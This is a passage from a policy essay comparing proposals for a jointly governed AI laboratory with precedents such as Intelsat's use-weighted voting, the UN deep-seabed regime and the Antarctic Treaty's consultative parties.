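Petropoulos and colleagues would therefore release models in different ways as they became more dangerous:

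1. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models, so that small companies could build on them.
2. When publication became too risky, qualified companies would receive the weights under licence and help to fund the laboratory in return.
3. If a model posed extreme security risks, the laboratory would keep the weights and offer only hosted access.

The sequence is reasonable, but it gives outsiders less access as the models improve. A non-member can have the same weights as a founder in the first stage, but by the third it has at best an account that the laboratory can close. Even a full member would mostly rely on hosted access, so its gain from membership would be a vote on how the laboratory used the model and whose access could be cut off.

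A member government's vote could still be valuable. European users who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had no formal part in the decision. In a joint laboratory, their governments would have had a vote, although a small state could be outvoted if the others agreed to restrict a model. A guarantee in the founding treaty would protect such a state better than a vote. For example, the treaty could require a large majority and a published reason before the laboratory suspended any member's access.

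The Airbus plan gives members more independence by letting each national entity own its finished model. No partner could then switch it off. The entities would need the weights of the shared model to adapt it, however, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site holding the weights has a 2% chance of losing them in a year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for *n* sites:

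- One site: 2%
- Four sites: about 8%
- Thirty-three sites: about 49%

Security risks would differ between sites, and an attacker would look for the weakest site. A small group of national entities could perhaps manage this by requiring all its members to meet the same security standard. A large group would have to restrict copies of the model weights, which would make newer members dependent on older ones.

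France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on *federated learning*, in which several centres train a shared model while each keeps its own data. This is useful for hospital records that cannot leave a country. But the method protects data better than it protects the model's weights, because a centre usually needs a copy of the model, or part of it, to do its share of the training.

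Researchers can also carry secrets out of a laboratory. Hoos and Irgens praise CERN for sending scientists home with new knowledge, and Petropoulos and colleagues want their proposed laboratory to spread techniques in the same way. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI companies rely on trade secrets more than patents. A frontier laboratory that let every researcher take its training methods home would soon lose those secrets, but forbidding this would deny members one of the main benefits of joining.

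The European plan tries to solve this by spreading open programmes among universities and companies across Europe, while usually keeping sensitive ones in secure buildings with their own staff. This seems the best approach. The laboratory could share research on how models work, testing methods and less dangerous models with everyone, much as CERN shares its results. It would keep the weights and training methods of its best models secret, but that secrecy would need renewed approval on a fixed schedule.

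Separating the programmes would be harder if the laboratory did military work. CERN's ban on such work makes it easier for India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, to both be associate members. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits of the partnership they propose. A laboratory with that aim would have good reason to refuse many countries that could safely join a civilian one.

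### Cost

The European laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is at least €10 billion a year, roughly eight times what member states pay CERN. The budget is still modest for the industry. Abecassis and colleagues cite forecasts that American technology companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

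Costs are rising too. Abecassis and colleagues start from about $480 million for a leading training run in 2025 and assume that the price grows 2.4-fold a year, and they start from $3 billion for a leading cluster and assume 1.9-fold growth:

- Training run in 2028: $0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion
- Cluster in 2028: $3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion

They warn that the method has serious limitations, and other forecasts they cite are several times higher. By their figures, the European plan's €25 billion would buy about one leading cluster, while the largest companies expected to own several. AI chips last only about four years, so members would soon have to pay to replace them.

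Defenders reply that success doesn't depend only on money. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with less computing power than its American rivals, and a public laboratory would not have to serve hundreds of millions of customers. Pataki and Reddel, also of the Centre for Future Generations, add that catching up gets more expensive the longer Europe waits. That is true if catching up is possible, but the rising cost could equally be a reason not to try, because the laboratory would have to keep spending to keep up.

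Abecassis and colleagues argue more convincingly that a partnership could be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier. It would still train researchers, assemble data and help governments judge other developers' models. Those benefits are real, but a much smaller laboratory could provide many of them. Governments should therefore decide in advance what they would do if the models fell behind. Tan and colleagues propose such a plan, with milestones and an orderly shutdown if the company fails to deliver.

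Funding would not make the laboratory fully independent either. The Oxford plan assumes that members can keep buying advanced chips, most of them from American companies. Singapore, which Tan and colleagues want as a founder, has been one of the five countries subject to the new American licensing requirement since November 2026. Members would control the chips they already had, but they would need the American government's cooperation to replace them.

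### Speed

New international organisations take years to negotiate, and a laboratory that opened in 2030 with a plan from 2025 would be out of date. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore recommend a Joint Undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC. EU law already provides for this form, and EuroHPC began operating ten months after its formal proposal.

Hoos and Irgens want a treaty between states instead, because it would protect the laboratory's funding and keep the Commission from controlling it. A treaty would also suit non-EU members better, because in a Joint Undertaking, Canada or Switzerland could have a vote on the board but would depend on EU legislation they could not vote on. Governments could start with a Joint Undertaking, which is faster to set up, and negotiate a treaty while the laboratory was working, provided the first agreement set a date for the change.

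An organisation can be legally established quickly and still be slow to get going. The EU's auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, after missing its recruitment target. Petropoulos and colleagues want their laboratory to set its own salaries and let programme directors award grants with little interference. Tan and colleagues would avoid much of the delay by starting before governments agree on a full structure. They think ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, using about 100,000 hours of chip time. This project would test whether the partners could work together, but it would provide little evidence of whether they could train a frontier model.

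### Purpose

A laboratory could also succeed technically but attract few users. Tan and colleagues note that public laboratories in Sweden, Singapore and Spain have produced language models that few people used. Even Mistral, a private company with good engineers, had less than 4% of the chatbot market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% worldwide in the summer of 2025. They conclude that a public developer has to think about customers from the start.

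The European plan is to concentrate on reliability, which hospitals, banks and governments need more than they need a popular chatbot. Private developers also want reliable models, which weakens the advantage of this focus. A public laboratory could still publish research that a company would not, and open its safety tests to outside experts from every member country.

Abecassis and colleagues think a jointly owned laboratory would attract talented researchers. They found that 87 of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning either came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left those countries for American companies, and many of them would need both a very good reason to return and a higher salary than public bodies usually pay.

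The most difficult objection is that a government can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model only months behind the closed frontier, for free. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the supply may stop, because licences can change and governments may forbid releases once open models become dangerous enough. This risk is serious enough to justify keeping the staff, data and computers needed to improve an existing open model if the next one never comes, which would cost far less than matching every new release from the United States. A permanent place at the frontier would be justified only if governments also valued a vote over the most capable models enough to keep paying for new clusters every few years.

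## Intelsat, an infrastructure governed by votes weighted by use

The European, Airbus and Oxford plans would each build an AI laboratory without the United States. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, is a precedent for sharing a technology with the country that dominates it. From 1964 to 2001 its members jointly owned a worldwide satellite network. An American company began with 61% of the votes and later had to accept a limit of 40%.

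### Comsat's majority

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why it chose not to. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and a global system would spread American influence in developing countries. The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T that served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three of its 15 directors appointed by the president, and told it to work with other nations.

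The American government kept the talks small because it expected developing countries to want one vote per state and feared that the Soviet Union would stall any negotiation at the United Nations. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reports that American representatives showed a draft to officials in London, Paris, Bonn and Rome before a conference in February 1964.

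The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) opened for signature that August. Each member had a *quota*, a fixed percentage that set both its share of the estimated $200 million cost and its share of the votes. Comsat's quota was 61.0%, Britain's 8.4%, and France's and West Germany's 6.1% each. Later members could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room, so Comsat would keep at least about 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

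That majority let Comsat pass ordinary decisions alone. On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, it needed at least 12.5 votes from other members. The 15 European founders had 30.5 votes, while Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could block these decisions if they voted together. But if 60 days passed without agreement on the satellites for the first global network, or on certain budgets, contracts and launches, Comsat needed only 8.5 more votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly that many, so if all three sided with Comsat, the Europeans could only delay the network.

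Comsat also managed the system for the other members. It proposed the budgets, selected most of the contractors and operated the satellites. The network covered every continent by 1969.

### The renegotiation

The other members accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements. These had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and give all parties a part in setting general policy. The target date was 1 January 1970, but the interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so delay favoured Comsat. The replacement took effect in February 1973.

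By 1969 Intelsat had grown from 11 member countries to 65, which handled 95% of international communications, according to *Intelsat Conference Public Relations, 1969* (1969). The American opening position was to keep "the essential INTELSAT concept" with some changes, according to *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The interim agreement had required the members to consider an alternative, a permanent organisation with a general conference and its own international staff. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis of the final text, which limited Comsat's votes and ended its management contract in early 1979.

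European governments also wanted the right to build separate satellite systems. The new agreement let them do so after consulting Intelsat, whose findings were only recommendations. But Europe depended on American rockets. According to a record published by the US State Department, an American negotiator told a European minister that the United States could not promise in advance to launch a satellite if Intelsat's finding was negative. Intelsat's recommendations could therefore affect whether a European satellite reached orbit.

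### Shares, seats and votes

The 1971 agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), replaced fixed quotas with *investment shares* based on use. Each March, Intelsat calculated each member's percentage of all members' satellite charges over the previous six months. That percentage became the member's share of ownership and of future capital costs, with a minimum of 0.05%. Members whose shares rose compensated those whose shares fell. All users, including those from countries that had not joined, paid the same rate for the same type of use.

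A Board of Governors planned and ran the satellites. Each government either took part itself or named a telecommunications company to do so. Members with a large enough share had their own governor, and several members could have one together if their combined share was large enough. The agreement aimed for about 20 governors from these two groups. Five or more small users from one region could also be represented by one governor however little they used the system, up to two such governors per region and five in all.

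A governor's votes matched the share of investment that came from international public services and certain similar domestic ones. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the excess went in equal parts to the other governors. The board tried to reach unanimity. If it failed, an important decision needed the support of either:

- at least four governors with at least two-thirds of the votes, or
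- all the governors except three, whatever their votes

A governor with 40% of the vote needed at least three others to pass or block a decision. Fewer could not block it because on a board of 22, for example, any 19 governors could overrule the other three.

Two larger bodies gave each member one vote and decided important matters by two-thirds of the votes cast. The Assembly of Parties, made up of governments, considered amendments and complaints but could only make recommendations on general policy. The Meeting of Signatories, which included the telecommunications companies, set general rules for charges, access by ground stations and the allocation of capacity. Small users therefore had an equal vote on the rules for fair access, even though the heaviest users had more control over spending. At CERN, members have equal votes on the budget too.

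### An example with five members

Suppose that five invented countries are the only members, each has its own governor, and all their use counts towards their votes.

| Member | Charges over six months | Investment share | Votes after the 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | $26.0 million | 52% | 40% |
| Brava | $15.5 million | 31% | 34% |
| Corin | $4.0 million | 8% | 11% |
| Dorne | $3.0 million | 6% | 9% |
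| Elmar | $1.5 million | 3% | 6% |

Arden's share is 12 percentage points over the limit, so each of the other four gains three. To pass a decision, four governors must agree and have at least 66.7% of the votes:

- Without Arden: 34 + 11 + 9 + 6 = 60%, which fails
- Without Brava: 40 + 11 + 9 + 6 = 66%, which fails
- Without Corin, Dorne or Elmar: 89%, 91% or 94%, which passes

Arden and Brava can each block a decision alone, while the three small members can do so only if at least two of them object. Without the limit, Arden and the small members would have 69% of the votes and could overrule Brava. The limit doubles Elmar's votes, but Brava benefits most because it gains a veto.

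The example leaves out the rule that all governors but three can pass a decision, because on a board of five it would let any two governors pass anything. On a board of 20, the rule would prevent Arden or Brava from blocking a decision alone.

In the Assembly, four of the five countries would have to agree if all voted, so any two could block a decision. Amendments approved there would also need ratification, either by two-thirds of the states with at least two-thirds of the investment shares, or by 85% of the states whatever their shares. The 40% limit didn't apply to ratification, so Arden could block the first route. In a large organisation, the second route would limit the biggest member's power. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown* gives the number of states at Intelsat's formation in 1971 as 85, so any 73 could have amended the agreement without American consent.

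Shares would also change with use. If Elmar doubled its use and the other members' use stayed the same, its share would rise to 3 ÷ 51.5, or about 5.8%. In a system valued at $200 million, it would pay the other members about $5.7 million for the added share.

### Intersputnik and privatisation

The Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Its agreement, published in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), cited the equality of states. The agreement distributed channels according to members' needs and allowed the organisation to lease any surplus to others. These terms looked fairer than Comsat's old majority, but Intersputnik stayed small. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the Soviet Union had less reason to build a global network because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic.

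Any ITU member could join Intelsat, whatever its form of government. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's government withdrew. Members with different political systems could share the network because none had to trust another with anything very dangerous.

Intelsat began to lose its near-monopoly as countries built national and then regional satellite systems, and by the 1990s fibre-optic cables were taking over much of its telephone traffic. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries. Because its rates had to be uniform, it had to give poor countries the same cuts and could not make up the loss by charging them more. Rich members became less willing to support Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive for doing so. In 2001 the members transferred the satellite business to a private company.

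The treaty organisation survives as ITSO, which oversees the company's public service obligations and protects certain orbital positions and frequencies that its members call their common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) asks member states to let its director general arrange public services if the company gives up any of those frequencies. After privatisation, the members kept some protection for access but lost their votes over how the satellites were run.

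### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that early Intelsat is a promising model for developing AGI, because it gave the United States primary control and its allies real influence. They don't claim that a joint AGI project would be a good idea in itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty, tentatively favours one. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people.

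The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the development work to one or more companies. Ownership would be divided as follows:

- the United States: 52%
- the other eight founders together: 15%
- countries "in good standing": 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population
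- other countries, companies and individuals that buy a stake: 23%

Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies and individuals would have none. The United States could make most decisions alone, as Comsat could in 1964. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders.

The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold only 77% of the shares, and the American share of the vote would be 52 ÷ 77, or about 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Only the need for six founders would then limit American power over major decisions, and the draft treaty omits that condition. A 40% limit on any country's votes, like Intelsat's, would solve the problem, but the United States would be less likely to accept it.

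Forethought would also give the founders physical means of control. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would split the encrypted weights among the founders so that using them required the consent of six. These measures could protect the Netherlands better than a few per cent of the votes, but a switch that nine governments could use would make the service less reliable.

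A country would be in good standing if it had not attacked members or trained a model with more than 10^27 operations without permission. It would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted hosted access, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. An autocracy could qualify, but the project's members would decide which countries did, and the draft provides no independent appeal. Intelsat's agreement, by contrast, offered member states binding arbitration. For most kinds of breach, the board had to give a member three months to comply before suspending its rights.

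The plan offers non-members little power. If all 184 UN members other than the founders were in good standing, each would receive an average of about 0.05% of the shares. A seat on the board would require more than 1% of the investment, and the plan has no equivalent of Intelsat's seats for groups of small users. Forethought admits that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but says it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

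The founders would replace these arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. That may be too late for the founders other than the United States. Intelsat's members expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so they could hope for better terms later. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to give up influence if its lead in AI grows. Renegotiating on a fixed date before AGI would give the other founders a better chance of improving their terms.

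*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* makes a competing proposal, which would leave development to companies with shareholders around the world, under rules set by a government. It argues that this would be more inclusive and practical than an Intelsat-style body, especially if AGI is close. Wider ownership could spread the profits, but poor countries could afford few shares, and the government setting the rules could still refuse them access.

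### What the leading state needs from others

Intelsat could sell the same service to every country because a telephone company that rented a satellite circuit, in Nigeria for example, threatened nobody. For the same reason, members could use inventions from Intelsat's development contracts in the shared system without paying royalties. Armed forces built separate systems for their secret communications. An AI project could not safely share a model on the same terms if the model was good at cyberattacks.

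Weighting votes by use also depends on open access. A country that wanted more influence over Intelsat could use more satellite capacity and pay for it. In an AI project, if members could refuse a country access, they could keep its use, and therefore its votes, close to zero. The rule would work better for a shared cluster that guaranteed every member some chip-hours, or for models safe enough to offer everyone.

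The United States also needed the cooperation of more countries for satellites than it does for AI. When commercial service began in June 1965, ground stations in Maine, England, France and West Germany connected North America with Western Europe. To reach Kenya, the network needed a station there and the Kenyan government's consent. It also needed radio frequencies, which countries allocated through an international body with one vote per state. Even a country with no satellite technology could therefore bargain with its consent to a station and its vote on frequencies.

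An American developer can train a model without Kenya's help, but it needs Taiwanese chips, Dutch chipmaking machines and foreign researchers, and it may also want foreign capital and electricity. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that the United States depends on allies more in AI than it did in satellites. But only a few countries can supply these things, and their leverage could fade if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips. Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan, the most important supplier, out of the founding members to make Chinese participation more likely, though Taiwan could join later.

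The United States also needs other countries not to steal model weights or race to build unsafe models, so China's restraint would be very valuable. Most countries could not afford a training run of 10^27 operations, so promising not to attempt one would give them little to trade for access.

They have more to offer as customers. The United States created Intelsat partly to win influence in developing countries, and it has a similar reason to want them to use American AI. A government that dislikes the American terms can now choose Chinese open weights, which are a much better alternative than Intersputnik was. One small country's refusal would hardly matter to an AI company, whereas a missing ground station left a gap in the satellite network. Countries that bought AI services together would have more influence, as European governments did when they negotiated jointly with the United States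 before the 1964 agreement.

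## The deep seabed and Antarctica

A country's votes on Intelsat's board depended on how much it used the satellites, so a country with little traffic had little influence over the budget. By contrast, every party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a share in the minerals of the deep seabed, even if it has no ships and no coast. The Antarctic Treaty falls between the two, since any member of the United Nations may join, but a new member helps make decisions only if it does substantial research on the continent. Chips and model weights fall under states' accepted sovereignty, while the deep seabed and Antarctica do not, which limits how much of either arrangement could work for AI.

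### The common heritage of mankind

Polymetallic nodules, potato-sized rocks containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. Mining companies are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that no state controls. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the few countries with the technology would divide up such areas. He proposed treating them as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea made it treaty law.

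The convention calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction *the Area*. Article 136, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, is a single sentence: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) lists the rules that give the principle its content:

- No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area or its resources.
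- Mining must benefit humanity as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries.
- All states may use the Area, but only for peaceful purposes.
- States must share the financial benefits fairly.

A miner that follows the rules owns the nodules it brings up, but nobody can buy or sell the deposits themselves. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, humanity is a proprietor of the seabed rather than an owner.

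The International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, exercises these rights on humanity's behalf. All parties to the convention, more than 170, are automatically members of the Authority. Each has one vote in the Assembly, which approves the budget and general policies. A 36-member Council negotiates the mining rules and supervises contracts, with advice from a commission of experts. The convention also provides for the Enterprise, a mining business that the Authority would run for everyone's benefit.

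Many members make little use of their equal vote. Only 85 members, about half, attended the Assembly in July 2026, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 49 were at least two years behind with their contributions. A small country has to pay for flights, lawyers and marine scientists before it can use its vote well, and it would face similar costs in an AI organisation.

### One site to mine and one in reserve

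A company that wants to mine the Area needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. Annex III of the convention (United Nations, 1982) requires the applicant to propose an area large and valuable enough for two mines. The applicant divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and gives the Authority its data on both. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant may mine the other.

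The rule works like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. Suppose a company has surveyed 120,000 square kilometres, and the nodules in the western half are twice as dense as those in the eastern half. If the company draws its line down the middle, the Authority can take the richer west. The company therefore does best to offer 45,000 square kilometres in the west and the remaining 75,000 in the east, which are worth the same:

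- Western part: 45,000 × 2 = 90,000 units
- Eastern part: (15,000 × 2) + (60,000 × 1) = 90,000 units

Developing countries receive a surveyed site without paying for the survey, but they still need ships, machines and capital to mine it, and a foreign company usually has to supply these. The Pacific island state of Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources, which holds exploration rights in reserved areas. That company is a wholly owned subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, according to Derrig and Hassanali (2025), in *Understanding Executive Order 14285*. Nauru can charge for its sponsorship, but the Canadian firm's shareholders would receive most of the profits. A country that received a reserved block of chip-hours but had no engineers to use it might have to make a similar deal.

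For two other types of mineral deposit, an applicant can offer the Enterprise a share of at least 20% in a future joint venture instead of a second site. The joint venture option would be easier to adapt to AI, because a developer can give away shares without dividing its cluster or copying its weights.

### Votes by interest group

The Assembly elects the Council's members from five groups:

- four large consumers or importers of the minerals
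- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
- four large exporters of the same minerals from mines on land
- six developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked or island states
- 18 countries that balance the Council by region

The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, most of its important decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any bloc can block them. The consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a bloc of four members, and the developing countries in the other two groups form a fourth bloc. A decision can therefore fail with 33 votes for and three against, if the three opponents belong to the same four-member bloc. The bloc rule lets each interest protect itself, whereas Intelsat gave large users more votes.

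The voting rules also protect investors. Once the expert commission recommends a contract, the Council can refuse it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every bloc. But rules for commercial mining require consensus, and the Council has been negotiating them for years. It again failed to finish them in July 2026, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause, mainly because scientists know little about the damage that mining would do.

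An AI council could have similar blocs for chip producers, states with frontier developers, large users and countries without frontier compute. Countries in the last bloc could then block decisions, a power the Oxford and Airbus plans do not guarantee them. But a council that took a decade to agree on rules would be of little use for models that are out of date within months. Blocs would be better suited to slower decisions, such as how to divide a cluster's computing time, than to decisions about releasing a particular model.

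### How industrial states changed the bargain in 1994

Industrial countries, led by the United States, objected to the 1982 terms. Six of them (the United States, France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan) passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed to recognise one another's licences. Derrig and Hassanali think this rival system could have worked, because its members were likely to control most of the mining technology and could buy the minerals.

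By July 1994, 61 countries had ratified the convention, nearly all of them developing, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). It was due to enter into force that November, but without the industrial states, the Authority would have had little money and few miners to regulate. After four years of informal talks, governments agreed on the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), which changed much of the original deal.

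| | 1982 terms | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mining technology | Miners had to offer it to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it was not for sale elsewhere | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it or obtain it through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Members had to finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must start with joint ventures |
| Production | Limits protected countries with mines on land | No limits, but a fund to assist developing countries that lose income |
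| Council votes | Large majorities or consensus | A bloc can stop a decision |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could eventually revise the system for everyone | That procedure no longer applies |

The *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and the sharing of revenue. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. In the debate, Mexico, which had ratified the convention in 1983, welcomed the compromise and said it had promoted the talks.

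Developing countries gave up most of the terms that would have helped them become miners themselves, and in return most industrial states joined the treaty. This was probably a sensible exchange, since a share of an industry that stayed outside the treaty would have been worth nothing. The United States got many of the changes it wanted and signed the 1994 agreement, but opposition from some Republican senators has prevented ratification ever since.

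The agreement even guarantees the United States a seat among the consumers on the Council if it wants one. In July 2026 the Assembly elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined. Countries bargaining with an AI power should therefore make their concessions take effect only when that power ratifies.

### American permits for the international seabed

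Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 to give American companies some legal security until a treaty was ready. It allows NOAA, the US ocean agency, to license exploration and mining in international waters. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and Lockheed Martin still holds two of them, according to AMTI's *Between Rocks and a Hard Place*. After that, few companies showed interest in the law until President Trump ordered NOAA on 24 April 2025 to process applications faster. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days.

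The subsidiary now has two applications for parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. One is to explore about 122,000 square kilometres. NOAA certified it in May 2026, according to *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*. Certification is a step towards a licence but does not permit any work at sea. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that NOAA had withheld the documents the public needed to comment (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

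The other application seeks permission to explore and to mine. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) invited anyone to comment on it in English and announced an online hearing on 13 October, with three minutes for each speaker. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

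Other companies have followed. Northey (2026), in *'Dot-com boom'?*, counted eight in May that were seeking permits for American or international waters. A Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* found that companies had sought or received American rights to an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half the size of the area the Authority has designated for mining there. Nobody has yet begun commercial deep-sea mining.

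Companies have applied under American law to mine areas that include about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries. If NOAA grants these applications, poorer countries could lose the part of the 1982 bargain that the 1994 agreement left them.

Republicans in Congress justify the policy by pointing to China. A memo from the House Committee on Natural Resources (2026) describes China as racing to dominate seabed mining and notes that it holds more exploration licences than any other country. Reducing dependence on one supplier of minerals is a reasonable aim, but China obtained its licences from the Authority. If the United States joined, it could compete for licences and vote on China's applications.

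Derrig and Hassanali consider the legal case against the United States fairly strong. The United States is not a party to the convention, but it has generally accepted the convention's rules as customary law, which binds all states. Its 1980 act also calls seabed minerals the common heritage of mankind. The American government could reply that nobody has settled what that phrase requires. A court is unlikely to decide the question, because the United States does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

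The Authority has responded cautiously. Its members agreed in July that it alone may regulate mining in the Area, but they did not agree to ask an international tribunal for an advisory opinion. The Council also extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract that month, even though the company's Canadian parent is seeking American permits. Many members wanted to keep the extension separate from an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. Keeping them separate respects due process, but it also means the parent has so far kept its rights under both systems.

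Other countries have some practical leverage. The industrial states' system of mutual recognition no longer exists, so Derrig and Hassanali expect a company mining on American authority to have trouble borrowing money and selling its minerals. Countries excluded from frontier AI have no similar leverage over a developer. Everyone already accepts that the developer owns its chips, so these countries can only refuse to buy its services.

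### Research as the price of a vote in Antarctica

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them (Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway) claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty freezes these claims without recognising or cancelling them, so nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim. It also bans military activity, guarantees freedom of research and allows inspectors to visit any station at any time.

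Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty. The 12 original signatories can always take part in decisions, but a later member can do so only while it shows its interest through "substantial scientific research activity", such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. Members with this right are called *consultative parties*. They decide by consensus, so each has a veto. In 2025, 29 of the treaty's 58 parties were consultative. The others can attend meetings and speak.

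A country can tell from the treaty roughly what it has to do to qualify, which was not true of the American Diffusion Rule. The test also ignores a country's form of government. China has been a consultative party since 1985. Meeting the test is expensive, but a country can reduce the cost by working with others. The Netherlands qualified in 1990 without building its own station, and its researchers use other countries' facilities.

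The system is weak because the existing consultative parties judge each applicant, and one objection is enough to keep it out. Canada and Belarus have both applied in recent years without gaining the necessary consensus. Czechia qualified in 2014, and the consultative parties admitted no other country between then and 2025. The original 12 would keep their status even if they stopped doing research.

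An AI organisation could adapt the test by giving a vote to any state that does serious research on AI safety. Such research would cost far less than building a frontier cluster, but it needs advanced models and chips. States that already had both could keep an applicant from qualifying by denying it access, so the organisation would have to guarantee applicants some computing time.

### Malaysia's campaign at the United Nations

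In 1982 the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the General Assembly that uninhabited lands such as Antarctica belonged to the international community. The next year Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put the "Question of Antarctica" on the Assembly's agenda. Malaysia objected that a small group of states had given itself authority over nearly a tenth of the world's land. The group was also negotiating rules for mining there, and most countries had no part in the talks. Malaysia wanted the United Nations to manage the continent for everyone, much as the Seabed Authority was to manage the Area.

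The consultative parties replied that the treaty was open to all, had kept the continent peaceful and had produced science that everyone could read. They also argued that common heritage could not apply where states already had territorial claims, and that reopening the treaty might revive old disputes. Most of this was true, but it didn't address the complaint that a poor country could join the treaty and still have no say over mining.

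The UN General Assembly commissioned a study of Antarctica and passed resolutions on it for years. Consensus broke down in 1985, and most of the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties then refused to take part in the votes. The Assembly never created a UN body for Antarctica, and in 2005 it stopped setting a date to return to the subject.

Malaysia's criticism helped to bring about some of the changes that followed. The treaty's members admitted India and Brazil as consultative parties in September 1983, let other parties attend their meetings from the same year, and published more of their documents. In 1991 they abandoned their plans for mining and agreed to ban it, although the ban owed more to environmental campaigners and to the governments of Australia and France than to Malaysia.

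Malaysia joined the Antarctic Treaty in October 2011 as a party without a vote, 28 years after it raised Antarctica at the UN General Assembly. Its campaign had made the group of voting members more open but had not ended their control. Admitting India and Brazil also made the group harder to describe as a rich countries' club. The states that hold frontier AI could do the same, offering places to a few large developing countries and leaving smaller ones with less support for a wider challenge.

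### Why chips and weights are not common heritage

The legal status of a mineral deposit depends on where it lies. On 19 November 2026 the United States auctioned exploration leases for 127,500 square kilometres of seabed off American Samoa. Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) criticises the sale but acknowledges that the area is under American jurisdiction, so the Authority has no power over it. A company bid $6 million (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), and humanity as a whole has no claim to a share.

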